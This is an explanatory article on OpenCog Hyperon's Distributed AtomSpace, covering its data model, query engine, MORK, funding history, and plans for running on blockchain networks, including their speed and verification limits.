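# OpenCog Hyperon's Distributed AtomSpace and the plan for decentralized AGI

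## What Hyperon is and why its makers want it decentralized

OpenCog Hyperon is an open-source software framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has pursued AGI since the 1980s, leads the project. Hyperon consists of a store of knowledge, a programming language that works on that store, and reasoning and learning methods that its makers hope will produce general intelligence when run together. They also want the finished system to run on computers owned by many different people, so that no single company or government controls it.

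*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest account of the design. The paper is long and informal, and mixes technical description with first-person recollection. It presents Hyperon as a mostly rewritten version of an older system, OpenCog, based on much the same theory of the mind.

### Atoms, the AtomSpace and MeTTa

Hyperon's unit of knowledge is the atom. An atom is either a node, which stands for a thing or a concept, or a link, which records a relation among other atoms. "Human" and "mammal" can each be a node, and a link can join them to record that human inherits from mammal, in other words that humans are a kind of mammal. In MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, this takes one line:

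`(Inherits human mammal)`

The AtomSpace stores all the atoms in a metagraph. Each link in an ordinary graph joins two items, while a link in a metagraph can join any number of items, including other links. For example, "Tom believes that human inherits from mammal" is a link from Tom to the link "human inherits from mammal". Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, explains in the 2023 paper that the team did not use an existing graph database because representing a metagraph as an ordinary graph takes extra dummy nodes that every search must treat specially, and because no existing query engine supported the kind of matching that MeTTa needs.

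That matching is the core of the language, and an example from the paper shows how it works. Suppose the AtomSpace holds one general rule and one fact:

```
(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))
(Fact (Human Plato))
```

Here `$x` is a variable, a blank that anything may fill. A program searches for two templates at once, `(Implies $a $b)` and `(Fact $a)`, where `$a` must have the same value in both. The fact sets `$a` to `(Human Plato)`. For the rule to match as well, `$x` must be `Plato`, which makes `$b` `(Mortal Plato)`. Most databases allow variables only in the query, but MeTTa also allows them in the stored knowledge, so a lookup can perform a logical inference.

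MeTTa programs are made of atoms. To evaluate an expression such as `(f a)`, the MeTTa interpreter searches the AtomSpace for an entry of the form `(= (f a) $r)` and continues with whatever matches `$r`. A function definition is therefore stored knowledge that another program can look up, reason about, or replace. Goertzel (2021), in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, calls MeTTa the system's lowest-level "language of thought", and the long-range hope is for a system that improves its own code. MeTTa can also call outside software, including whole neural networks, by wrapping it in a "grounded" atom, but MeTTa queries cannot inspect the software inside.

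### Why the design needs one shared store

Hyperon's makers plan to run several methods from different branches of AI on the same AtomSpace. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) reasons with uncertain statements to draw conclusions that are likely to hold. Economic Attention Allocation gives atoms importance values that spread along their links. Atoms whose values exceed a set threshold make up the system's working memory, so it can focus on a small part of a very large store. Other methods search the store for recurring patterns or evolve new programs by variation and selection.

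All of these read and write the same atoms. For example, Rejuve Biotech, a company associated with SingularityNET, studies fruit flies that live five to eight times longer than normal ones. A pattern-finding program might write an atom recording that a gene variant appears repeatedly in the long-lived flies. PLN could take that atom as a premise and conclude, with suitable uncertainty, that a related human gene is worth studying. Attention allocation could then raise the importance of everything linked to that gene, which would steer the next search. Nobody has to write converters between these programs, and all of them can use a partial result as soon as it is stored.

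Goertzel and his co-authors hope that when one method gets stuck, another can pick up its intermediate results and continue. They call this "cognitive synergy." They hold that human-like thought requires all these processes to run at once in one large AtomSpace. The whole architecture depends on this hypothesis.

### How it differs from a large language model

A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT, stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights. Nobody can find the entry for "human inherits from mammal" in those weights, or correct it without changing anything else. Both are simple in an AtomSpace. Hyperon's makers still want to use LLMs, but as components. Potapov likens LLMs to reflexes or instincts, with explicit knowledge and reasoning controlling them.

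He argues for putting them in that position with an example from chess. An LLM asked to play, he says, will at best hand the game to a specialist program such as MuZero. This arrangement fails if the LLM is asked to play on two boards and move the same type of piece on both at every turn, because the LLM has no representation of either board and MuZero cannot process the instruction. The two would need a shared representation of the situation, which he intends the AtomSpace to provide.

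Parts of this case are now out of date. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that LLMs had difficulty with the systematic multi-step reasoning that groundbreaking theorems require. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which had gone unproven for 167 years.

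The point about shared state has held up better, though not in a way that helps Hyperon in particular. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel chairs, reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning state between requests. Keeping a working state evidently matters a great deal, but the adapter did this without a metagraph.

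### Distributed and decentralized

A system is distributed when it runs on several machines. It is decentralized when several parties run it and none of them controls the whole. An AtomSpace on five servers in one company's rack is distributed, but the company can read all of it, change any of it or switch it off. If five strangers each owned one of the servers and kept it at home, the software might do the same job, but no single owner could do those things to the whole system. This arrangement brings new problems, because one owner may unplug a machine, another may send back false answers, and somebody has to pay for the electricity.

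Hyperon uses separate systems for distribution and decentralization. The Distributed AtomSpace (DAS) stores and queries an AtomSpace across several machines, and its 2023 prototype ran on a cluster of five servers. For decentralization, the project plans to use blockchains, networks whose computers jointly check a common record, and above all ASI:Chain, which SingularityNET and its partners are building. Goertzel (2021) made the same distinction at the start of the redesign, in an April 2021 thread on the *AGI Discussion Forum* mailing list. He listed a distributed AtomSpace as one of two key pieces of work and added that, layered on SingularityNET's platform, it would become the foundation for decentralized AtomSpaces.

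That second layer is optional, as the 2023 paper states that Hyperon can operate "perfectly well" without any of the blockchain tools. It would then run on ordinary centralized server farms behind firewalls, and the difficulty would be connecting parts of the system that belong to different owners. DAS could therefore succeed even if the blockchain plan fails, and a working blockchain would not be evidence that the AtomSpace can produce AGI.

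Some of the paper's reasons for decentralizing Hyperon are practical. A decentralized network could draw on spare capacity in home computers and in server farms built for mining cryptocurrency, pay people for hardware and data, and leave them in control of the data they supply. The main reason is political. Goertzel thinks a good outcome is less likely if a small group, such as the leadership of one nation or corporation, controls the first powerful AGIs, and he offers the internet and Linux as better models.

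### From Webmind to Hyperon

This conviction is older than blockchains. In 1995 Goertzel posted a web page announcing a future run for US president on a "decentralizationist" platform, though he was still too young to hold the office. In the late 1990s he made his first large attempt at AGI, Webmind, which was meant to run many self-organizing AI agents across the internet. His early designs combined this with strong encryption, but by his own account the technology of the time was inadequate.

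Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, was more centralized. Webmind's main loop cycled through its agents, each of which carried its own set of functions. Novamente's loop instead cycled through cognitive processes, such as reasoning and attention, that all acted on a common AtomSpace. Goertzel attributes the change partly to hardware. A design like Webmind's suits a machine with many thousands of independent processors, while ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor separate, are better suited to something like Novamente. Novamente made the common store central and dropped the idea of agents spread across the internet. A decentralized Hyperon would have to combine a common store with agents spread across the internet.

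In 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as open-source code under the name OpenCog, a version now known as OpenCog Classic. It proved hard to scale and use. When Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, the OpenCog side was considerably slower than the neural side. Few outside developers joined, and Goertzel concedes that the project "pretty much failed" to build the large community its name implied. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a blockchain-based marketplace for AI services, and by early 2021 the OpenCog developers had a prototype of Hyperon.

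Linas Vepstas, who had written OpenCog's pattern matcher, warned in the April 2021 thread that rewriting from scratch is a dire mistake in most cases, and slow and expensive in most of the others. He also said the AtomSpace was already distributed, since friends could each run one and send atoms and queries to each other over the internet. Another participant, Adrian Borucki, objected that this was only a *remote* AtomSpace. A distributed one would split its data over perhaps 100 machines, send each query to all of them and pool the answers. Vepstas replied that a simple program could do the pooling. His network of friends has several owners and no blockchain, which may be enough among people who trust each other. There is a case for a blockchain when the owners lack that trust.

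Goertzel answered that the team would work out its requirements before deciding what to rewrite, and it eventually rewrote most of the system. In November 2025 the ASI Alliance, a group of blockchain projects that includes SingularityNET, unveiled a version called Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1.

### Who builds it and who pays

Three organizations back Hyperon, and Goertzel heads all of them, according to DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*. According to its own description, reproduced by LittleSis, a database of influential people and organizations, the OpenCog Foundation is a non-profit dating from 2011 whose task is to foster research and guide the project's development. SingularityNET supplies money and developers, and plans to offer Hyperon as a service on its marketplace. The company TrueAGI aims to sell Hyperon-based AI to businesses,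 and its GitHub account hosts the main code repository. The code is open to anyone, but Goertzel and colleagues admit that, up to 2023, a small group at SingularityNET and TrueAGI had carried out the work in a "somewhat insular manner".

Money was scarce for most of the project's history. LittleSis also reproduces OpenCog's list of past backers, which includes Hanson Robotics (maker of the humanoid robot Sophia), Goertzel's consulting firm Novamente LLC, and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, which channeled government grants to the project. The list also includes the financier and convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, through his foundation. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel estimates that Epstein gave about $360,000 in total to support his work over some seventeen years, and says he regrets taking it. He says about $100,000 of this came after Epstein's 2008 sentencing, but the payments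 he lists for those years add up to about $260,000. Some of the money served as the private contribution that Hong Kong required before awarding a grant. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, Connor Mycroft of the South China Morning Post traced at least US$113,000 from Epstein for OpenCog between 2010 and 2015, which helped secure at least HK$8.9 million in government grants. Mycroft found no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

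SingularityNET is now the main visible funder. In October 2024, *Grants for developing AI code in MeTTa language* (Goertzel, 2024) invited outside developers to apply for money to build parts of Hyperon. *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants* (Knowles, 2025) reported that SingularityNET had awarded more than $1 million to 16 projects by February 2025.

SingularityNET's finances are tied to a cryptocurrency. In July 2024 it began merging its token, AGIX, and those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, into Fetch.ai's token, FET. The FET in circulation was worth about $218 million in June 2026, according to figures in CoinDesk's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. Goertzel explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260* that the three foundations stayed separate and aimed to gain the scale of a large company without a corporate merger. Ocean has since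 left. Forkast reports Ocean's claims that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens belonging to an independent treasury and that the alliance's governance was "administratively heavy, slow". Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute this.

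## How the Distributed AtomSpace stores and finds knowledge

DAS has to hold more atoms than fit in one machine's memory. It also has to answer searches quickly, because Hyperon's reasoning and learning programs search it constantly. Andre Senna, who leads the design of DAS and previously worked on Webmind and Novamente, argues in the 2023 paper by Goertzel and colleagues that putting the atoms in an existing database that can run on many machines is not enough.

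Indexing is part of the difficulty. An index lets a database go straight to the matching entries instead of reading everything, but different searches need different indexes. Finding every atom whose name begins with "gene" takes a text index, while finding every link that points to a given atom takes a table with an entry for each atom. Senna would also like geographic indexes and several other types, and he knows of no database that offers them all.

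Caching is also a problem. A cache keeps copies of data in fast memory, close to the program that will probably need them next. Most databases decide what to keep by assuming that a program will soon return to an item it has just read or move on to one stored nearby. But an AI program following a chain of reasoning might jump from a fruit fly gene to a human disease to a drug, and these may be stored far apart and not have been read for a long time. Senna writes that standard caching policies "underperform badly" in Hyperon.

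DAS therefore adds its own software layer on top of several databases and manages its own cache. SingularityNET's *DAS*, the user guide for an early Python version, is the most detailed public account of its parts. SingularityNET has since rewritten DAS in C++, so some details may have changed.

### Handles

Every atom has an identifier called a handle. DAS computes it with MD5, a hash function that turns any input into a short, random-looking string of fixed length. For a node, the input is its type and name. In the guide, the node with type `Concept` and name `human` has the handle `af12f10f9ae2002a1607ba0b47ba8407`. For a link, the input is its type and the handles of the atoms it joins.

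This removes the need for a central registry. If handles were serial numbers, two machines that each added a "human" node would need a common authority to assign both nodes the same number. With hashes, each machine computes the same handle independently, so if their data are later combined, the two "human" nodes are already the same node. The idea dates back to at least August 2018, when SingularityNET's AI team included it in *Distributed Atom Space* (2018), an early draft of the requirements for DAS.

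The drawback is that DAS treats any two nodes with the same type and name as one entity, even if their contributors meant different things. If one contributor adds "mercury" for the planet and another adds it for the metal, the two nodes will merge unless the contributors have agreed on different names or types. This is easy within one team but harder among strangers.

### Two databases behind one interface

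The 2023 prototype used two databases, MongoDB and Redis. MongoDB stores each item as a document with named fields and can search by the content of any field. Redis is simpler and very fast, and it returns whatever is stored under a given key. DAS keeps the properties of atoms, such as their names, in MongoDB, and the connections between atoms in Redis.

A component called AtomDB sits between the databases and the rest of the system. It sends each request to the database with the right index, so a search for names that fit a text pattern goes to MongoDB, while a request for all the links pointing to "human" goes to Redis. The rest of DAS does not depend on which database holds what, so the developers can replace a database without rewriting the search code.

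In *SingularityNET (AGIX) Unveils Distributed Atomspace (DAS) for Advanced AI Knowledge Management*, Moen (2024) describes another index that DAS builds. For each pattern, the index lists the places in the knowledge base that fit it, much as a web search engine's index lists the pages that contain each word. A search for "anything that inherits from plant" can then go directly to its matches. The index takes up a lot of storage because each link fits many patterns. For example, "ent inherits from plant" also fits "ent inherits from anything" and "ent has some relation to plant".

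### One query from start to finish

The guide's example knowledge base has 26 links and 14 nodes, which stand for living things and for categories such as "mammal". Twelve links record that one thing inherits from another. The other 14 record seven similarities, each of which needs a link each way because links run in one direction.

Suppose a program searches this data for everything that is similar to a human and is also a plant:

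```
(Similarity human $x)
(Inheritance $x plant)
```

The query engine finds three matches for the top line: monkey, chimp and ent. (Ents are the walking, talking trees in *The Lord of the Rings*.) It finds two matches for the bottom line, vine and ent. Since `$x` must have the same value in both lines, the engine keeps only what is on both lists:

{monkey, chimp, ent} ∩ {vine, ent} = {ent}

It returns "ent" along with the two links that justify the answer. Database engineers call this step a join. The engine could also perform the join by taking one list and checking each entry against the other condition. This would take two checks if it started from the plants and three if it started from the things similar to humans. The choice of starting list makes a much bigger difference in a large store.

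Another query in the guide looks for any three things that are all similar to one another:

```
(Similarity $a $b)
(Similarity $b $c)
(Similarity $c $a)
```

This time the query specifies no starting atom. The 14 similarity links form 26 two-step paths, and a simple engine would check whether each one closes into a triangle. Only six do, and all six connect human, monkey and chimp in different orders. A million atoms with 100 similarity links each would produce ten billion paths to check.

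When one machine holds all the data in memory, each check takes roughly a ten-millionth of a second. If the link that would close the triangle is on another machine, checking for it requires a network message, which takes hundreds or thousands of times as long even within one building. Machines can combine many checks into one message, but they must then exchange long lists of partial results, most of which the next step discards.

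It helps to keep atoms that often appear in the same queries on the same machine. The 2018 draft would let users move groups of atoms to a chosen server, pin them there, or copy them to several servers. But an arrangement that suits one AI program may not suit another, and the programs keep creating new links. The team expected searches across servers to be slower. The draft's target for a request that needed only one server was about the same time as in an ordinary AtomSpace, while the target for requests that needed several servers was at least five a second.

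### The local cache and the attention broker

DAS can avoid many network messages if the atoms a program needs are already stored locally. Senna's design puts a small local AtomSpace inside the MeTTa interpreter. Programmers do not have to know whether an atom is local or remote, but they can write patterns that set which atoms move between the local AtomSpace and the main server. For example, a program that studies aging in flies might locally keep every link that includes one of the genes it is working on.

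Another component, the attention broker, tracks how important each atom is in different contexts. According to a 2025 README for the project, the broker updates these values from users' queries using "Hebbian networks", which are based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that connections strengthen between things that are active together. If queries often involve both "human" and "chimp", the connection between them strengthens, and interest in one then raises the importance of the other. Because each context has its own values, a biologist's queries need not affect what a financial program finds.

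DAS can use these values to put the more important results first. In a large store, "human" might have millions of links, and a reasoning program may have time to try only a few hundred. This ranking could matter more than speed, because the number of possible chains of inference grows too quickly for any hardware to try them all. But a ranking that learns from past queries will favor atoms that were useful before, and it could rank an obscure fact too low when a new problem requires it. SingularityNET does not appear to have published any test of whether the ranking improves reasoning.

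Much of this was unfinished in the Python version. SingularityNET warned in the guide that users would notice a delay on each remote call because the cache was "not in place yet". SingularityNET's programming reference for the same version lists caching as off by default.

The Python version also made new knowledge slow to spread. A new atom stayed in the local store until the program sent it to the server with a `commit` command. If the local and remote versions of an atom differed, the program got the local one. According to the guide, searching both stores in a single query was "not implemented yet", although Moen described the query engine as combining local and remote information.

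This gap could cause a search to miss an answer. Suppose a program records locally that a fly gene resembles a human gene, and the server holds a link from that human gene to a disease. A search for fly genes that resemble human disease genes would find nothing, because each store has only half of the match. The program would have to commit its new atom or download the server's link before searching. The ASI Alliance page *How does the DAS work* advertises that many AI agents can read and write at once and share what they learn "in real time". The Python version did not share this knowledge automatically, although cognitive synergy depends on such sharing.

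The team's 2018 plan was more ambitious. If two servers changed their copies of the same atom at the same time, DAS would reconcile the copies with methods suited to their meaning, such as PLN's rules for combining evidence. It would reconcile the most important atoms first. Users could choose how much computing time to devote to keeping copies consistent, and DAS would favor speed over consistency if it could not achieve both.

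### Hash conflicts and hostile writers

Two different atoms can, in principle, have the same MD5 handle. The 2018 draft required DAS to resolve such a conflict immediately if both atoms were on one server, or otherwise when a request first brought them together. In the later guide, SingularityNET acknowledged that handles were not guaranteed to be unique and that conflict handling was only planned. A March 2026 copy of the C++ version's README does not specify the hash function or mention conflicts, so it is unclear whether the problem remains.

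Among 300 million atoms, the chance that any two share an MD5 handle by accident is less than one in a billion trillion, but an attacker could create a conflict deliberately. Cryptographers have known since 2004 how to construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash, and an ordinary computer can now do it in seconds. An attacker could create two such atoms, wait until other people had linked to the harmless one, and then write the other under the same handle. Because links refer to atoms by handle, those links would then lead to the substitute.

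Both names in this attack would contain stretches of gibberish, though these might go unnoticed among millions of machine-generated identifiers. The attacker also could not replace an existing atom such as "human", because nobody knows a practical way to match the MD5 hash of an input that someone else chose. A modern hash function such as SHA-256 would prevent the attack but would make handles longer.

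Even with a better hash function, anyone with permission to write could carry out a much simpler attack by turning a well-supported statement into a doubtful one without changing its handle. This is possible because the handle covers only the data that defines an atom, not extra information attached to it, such as how likely a statement is to be true. In one of the guide's examples, a program adds a truth value to the node "earthworm" and the handle stays the same. If the attention broker learned from everyone's queries, a hostile user might also be able to push atoms up the rankings by sending a flood of searches.

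SingularityNET's shared test server for the Python version relied on users following a request in the guide not to commit changes, since these would affect everyone. That is reasonable for a demonstration, and a company running DAS privately can control who has access. But an AtomSpace with many owners would need a dependable way to decide who may write and to trace who changed what. The project intends to use its blockchain for this, among other things.

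### MORK

Hyperon's developers are also building a much faster engine, MORK (MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel), which keeps atoms in a single machine's memory. MORK's goal, according to its README, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, is to load, search and transform more than a billion atoms on a high-end workstation.

MORK stores atoms in a structure called a trie, in which entries that begin the same way share a branch. In the animal example, `(Similarity human monkey)`, `(Similarity human chimp)` and `(Similarity human ent)` share everything up to the last word. The trie stores the common part once, then splits into three. To find everything similar to a human, a program follows the shared branch to the split and reads the endings.

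Tries can also speed up comparisons of large sets. If one set has no entries that begin a certain way, the engine can skip all such entries in the other set without checking them one by one. The developers want MORK to perform intersections like the one that found "ent" across entire AtomSpaces. They also aim to use all 128 processor cores of a test machine, with speed increasing in proportion to the number of cores.

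This speed comes with restrictions. TrueAGI's wiki for MORK, last edited in December 2025, gives a maximum of 64 for expression size, symbol size and the number of times variables can appear. A paragraph of text is therefore too long to be a single symbol. The limits are meant to steer programmers away from slow methods and toward, for example, splitting one huge matching problem into many small ones. Memory is less of a hard limit, since MORK can save a store to disk and load parts of it as needed.

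On Hyperon's forum, the project describes DAS as the component for very large knowledge bases and MORK as the in-memory engine for operations that need extreme efficiency. DAS can use any database for storage, according to the same description. It can read atoms from MORK and from the ordinary database PostgreSQL, but the C++ README says it does not yet send newly created atoms back to either. A program could therefore search MORK's atoms through DAS and draw a conclusion from them, but other programs using MORK would not see that conclusion.

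MORK's developers list running it across several machines only as a possible later step, so it does not replace DAS. But if MORK reaches its target, a single workstation could hold more than three times as many atoms as the largest DAS test SingularityNET has described. DAS would then be needed mainly for far larger stores, or where the owners of the knowledge are unwilling to put it all on one machine.

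### Releases and tests

For that test, the proof of concept in the 2023 paper, Senna's team loaded 300 million atoms onto five servers, three running Redis, one running MongoDB and one running DAS itself, and ran simple AI algorithms on them. He called the response times for typical queries "encouraging" but gave no figures and did not specify the queries. The type of query matters because Redis can fetch the links of one atom quickly from a store of almost any size, while a search for triangles might take hours.

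The test does show that the design can hold a lot of data. It averaged 60 million atoms per server, while the 2018 draft required only five to ten million, though the draft also called for most atoms to be in fast memory beside the AI programs. Potapov sets a far higher target in the same paper, writing that Hyperon must scale to at least the amount of information that large language models absorb. Companies train those models on trillions of words.

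SingularityNET connected DAS to MeTTa in late 2023 and presented it publicly in June 2024, at an event for an alpha (early test) release of Hyperon. It then moved to the C++ version and froze the Python code and the original proof of concept. The new version runs separate programs for searching, tracking attention, creating links, drawing inferences and evolving new solutions. Work was still under way on March 2, 2026, when the code had 109 open issues (reported bugs and planned tasks) on GitHub. Outside interest seemed small, as only 15 GitHub users had bookmarked the project.

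Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 followed in November 2025, about seventeen months after the earlier alpha. In the ASI Alliance's announcement, Goertzel said the team now had "extremely fast and scalable" versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa. The announcement includes no measurements and limits the claim to "sparse, pattern-heavy tasks", with denser workloads to come later. In sparse data, each atom has few links. Density matters because the number of paths in a search like the one for triangles grows with the square of the number of links per atom.

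The claims for MORK are bolder. Its developers write in the README that it has the "potential" to speed up important tasks by thousands to millions of times. A press release carried by DL News describes it as "in many ways the most efficient" in-memory graph database available. Igor Malovytsia, a SingularityNET researcher, goes further in MEXC's interview *Tasks that once would have taken millions of years can become feasible* (2025). Large speedups over Hyperon's earlier code are plausible because that code was slow, but they would not show that MORK is faster than established graph databases.

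As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent benchmark of either DAS or MORK. A useful benchmark would load the same data into both systems and an established graph database such as Neo4j, run the same joins on each, and measure how the times change as the data and the number of machines grow. MORK's developers set one public target for comparison, a top-three result in the One Billion Row Challenge, but that contest tests how fast a program can summarize a large file of temperature readings and involves no graph searches.

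Alpha 1 also did not connect DAS to the blockchain. A week after the launch, Sandra (2025), a user on Hyperon's forum, asked whether the framework could run on the test network for ASI:Chain, which the alliance had unveiled the same day, and the provisional answer was "not yet".

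## How Hyperon is meant to run on a blockchain network

Suppose a laboratory keeps an AtomSpace about fruit fly genes and a hospital keeps one about human diseases. To find out which of its fly genes resemble human disease genes, the laboratory needs a search that joins both stores. The hospital will want to be paid and to know who is asking, and the laboratory will want some assurance that the hospital's server really ran the search. DAS by itself does not provide payment, identification or verification, and it does not need to when it is used inside a single company.

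Blockchains have standard methods for payment and identity. Participants pay with tokens, which are units of digital money that the network tracks, and sign requests with a private key, a long secret number. Anyone can check a signature without learning the key. A valid signature shows that the request came from whoever holds the key, but not who that is. The ASI Alliance also advertises "capability-based" access controls for ASI:Chain. A capability gives its holder one specific right, such as adding atoms to one part of a store. Combined with a permanent record of changes, these controls would make a hostile writer much easier to trace and shut out.

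Participants have a harder time agreeing on what a machine computed. Blockchains usually reach agreement by having many computers check the same work. Checking a payment takes little more than a subtraction, but checking a search through 300 million atoms could take as long as the search itself.

### The SingularityNET marketplace

SingularityNET's marketplace already handles payment between strangers. A developer lists an AI service in a blockchain registry, and users pay in tokens each time they call it. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025), a review of the main AI token projects, explains that the tokens pass through an escrow contract, which holds a user's deposit until the provider claims its fee.

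A separate blockchain transaction for every call would be slow, so SingularityNET uses payment channels, which work like a bar tab. For example, a user might deposit 10 tokens and make 500 calls at 0.01 tokens each. With each call the user signs a note for the new total, and at the end the provider submits only the last note, for 5 tokens. The blockchain then processes one settlement instead of 500.

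The AI services run on the providers' own servers, and the blockchain has no reliable way to check their answers. Escrow and reputation scores give providers a reason to behave well, but Mafrur points out that they cannot guarantee correct results. In the earlier search for something that is both a plant and similar to a human, if a provider returns "ent" with the two links that justify it, the user can check both links. But if the provider skipped half the data to save money and missed another match, the user could discover this only by repeating the search. Users could pay only when several providers agree, but this multiplies the cost, and it does not work if only the hospital has the hospital's data.

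In the 2023 paper, Jan Horlings, SingularityNET's chief product officer, says Hyperon would be one very general service among many specialized ones, and other developers could connect their services to it. A program called AI-DSL would read descriptions of what each service does, compare price, speed and reputation, and combine services to meet a request. This depends on a good supply of services, but Mafrur found that usage of such marketplaces "remain[s] modest" and that many offerings differ little from what is available elsewhere. Developers hesitate to join a marketplace with few users, which leaves it short of the distinctive services that would attract users.

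### The 2023 plan, layer by layer

Goertzel and colleagues planned to treat the parts of Hyperon as agents in this marketplace. Each DAS component would be a SingularityNET agent, and so would each local AtomSpace together with its MeTTa interpreter. The other layers were:

- **HyperCycle**, a blockchain project that would supply a container for each agent (a package with the software it needs to run) and carry secure messages between agents.
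- **NuNet**, a network for sharing computing power, which would decide where each container runs and manage it there.
- **Rholang**, the programming language into which MeTTa scripts would be compiled, or translated, when they needed to deal with other agents.

In the example, the hospital's AtomSpace and the laboratory's AtomSpace would be separate agents. NuNet might place a third agent, which helps the laboratory with its analysis, on a stranger's idle home computer. All three would exchange messages through HyperCycle.

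HyperCycle's design is "ledgerless", meaning that its nodes don't each store a full record of all transactions. Goertzel recalls in the 2023 paper that when he was designing decentralized AI in the 1990s, the idea of giving every node such a record never occurred to him "because of its obvious non-scalability".

Lucius Greg Meredith developed Rholang for an earlier blockchain, RChain. Rholang is a concurrent language, so its programs consist of many processes that can run at the same time and send each other messages. Its database, RSpace, handles messages and requests that arrive in either order. If a hospital's data arrives before a laboratory's process requests it, RSpace stores the data. If the request comes first, RSpace stores the rest of the process and resumes it when the data arrives. This suits agents on distant machines because other processes can keep running while one waits for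 a slow reply.

The work on Rholang also led to changes in MeTTa. A MeTTa query can normally look inside stored expressions, which is useful within a single AI system but risky when the query comes from a stranger. Goertzel and colleagues therefore planned "sealed terms", which outside queries cannot inspect.

### A program's path through the network

As Meredith describes it, the laboratory would sign its MeTTa program and send it to a gateway, which would forward it to one of the network's nodes. The node would run a modified version of RNode, the software that executes Rholang, and its compiler would translate the program from MeTTa.

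The signature identifies the laboratory's wallet, which must contain enough tokens to pay for the computing and storage. The charge also protects the network, because anyone trying to overwhelm it with requests would have to pay for each one. The node then executes the program and produces a run log, a record of the execution for the other nodes to verify. The laboratory can receive its result after the other nodes finish verifying the log, or "optimistically" as soon as the first node is done. If it takes the early result, it relies on a single node until the others have checked it.

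The nodes use CBC Casper to agree on which results to accept. Each keeps a copy of the same state, so the network can continue if one fails. According to DL News, the test version of ASI:Chain combines Casper with delegated proof of stake, in which token holders commit their tokens to the nodes they want to check results. Influence depends on tokens rather than the number of accounts because one person can create thousands of accounts for free.

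This process can establish only that a node executed the program correctly on the atoms it had. If the hospital has recorded a gene wrongly, some of those atoms will be false, and every node will reach the same wrong conclusion.

Privacy is another difficulty. If every node keeps a copy of the state, any patient data the program uses could end up on strangers' machines. The ASI Alliance promises strong encryption and access controls, but computing on data that stays encrypted takes a lot of computation. The hospital might prefer to run the search on its own server and send out only the answer, but then the other nodes would have no run log to check.

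### Do more nodes make it faster?

Meredith reported in 2023 that RNode handled about 1,000 transactions per second per node per processor, where a transaction is one completed transfer of data from a provider to a consumer. He gave no test conditions. He also said that MeTTa execution "scales as a network adds nodes that also add processors".

Suppose a network has ten nodes, each with eight processors that can handle 1,000 transactions per second. If every node has to repeat all the work to check it, the network can process at most 8,000 transactions per second, the same as a single node, rather than the 80,000 it could process if the nodes divided the work. The other nine nodes make the network more reliable and harder to corrupt, but no faster.

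Checking may be cheaper than running. ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain*, the project's main web page, describes each contract as "executed once then validated via decentralized proof process". ASI:Chain also uses a "blockDAG", a structure that lets several nodes add blocks of transactions side by side instead of in a single line, so different nodes can run different programs at once. If there are *n* nodes, and checking a program takes a fraction *f* of the work of running it, the most the network can do compared with one node is:

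*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*f*)

If checking takes as much work as running (*f* = 1), the network is only as fast as one node, however many nodes join. If checking takes a tenth of the work, ten nodes are about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred are about 9.2 times as fast. At that ratio the network can never be more than ten times as fast as one node, because each node spends more of its time checking the others as the network grows. The alliance has not published a value for *f*.

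To exceed this limit, the network has to stop requiring every node to check everything. ASI:Chain's design divides the nodes into groups called shards, each of which handles its own share of the work. Ten equal shards could do ten times as much work as one if their tasks were independent, but Hyperon's tasks often are not. A search may need to join atoms from several shards, which requires the slow messages between machines that DAS is designed to avoid. Sharding also weakens security if it divides a fixed number of nodes, because an attacker who could not take over a network of 100 nodes might be able to take over a shard of ten.

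In ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025), Goertzel says shards solve the "blockchain trilemma", the difficulty of making one network fast, secure and decentralized. Each shard, he says, can use a method of agreement suited to its purpose, so one for high-speed trading can differ from one for places with unreliable internet. This lets each application choose its own trade-off, but a shard that gains speed by giving up some security is still less secure.

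Running ordinary Hyperon reasoning on a blockchain could make it much slower. Suppose a query needs one million lookups and each counts as one transaction. At 1,000 transactions per second, one processor would take 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Eight processors working perfectly in parallel would take 125 seconds. An ordinary program with the data in memory, at a ten-millionth of a second per lookup, would take about a tenth of a second. The search for triangles with ten billion paths would take the single blockchain processor almost four months.

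### Most of the reasoning moves off-chain

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026), Goertzel proposed running most of the logic and statistical pattern-finding off-chain, on ordinary computers "in the normal way". Only a small set of especially valuable decisions about which reasoning step to take next would be made on-chain, with their secrets split among many nodes for safety. The programmer would choose what runs on-chain and what runs off-chain using MeTTa-IL, a compiler that maps MeTTa to on-chain operations.

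The 2023 plan already allowed for some of this, since MeTTa scripts needed Rholang only when they dealt with other agents. But Meredith also presented Rholang as a way to make MeTTa run faster in general. By the arithmetic above, that could not work for heavy searches unless on-chain execution became thousands of times faster.

Running the reasoning off-chain solves the speed problem but leaves much of it unchecked. If the hospital searches its own AtomSpace, the blockchain can record who asked, who paid and what answer the hospital gave, but it cannot show that the answer is right. Mafrur finds the same weakness in existing AI marketplaces. Cortex, a blockchain that runs AI models inside its contracts, is a rare exception and has had limited adoption.

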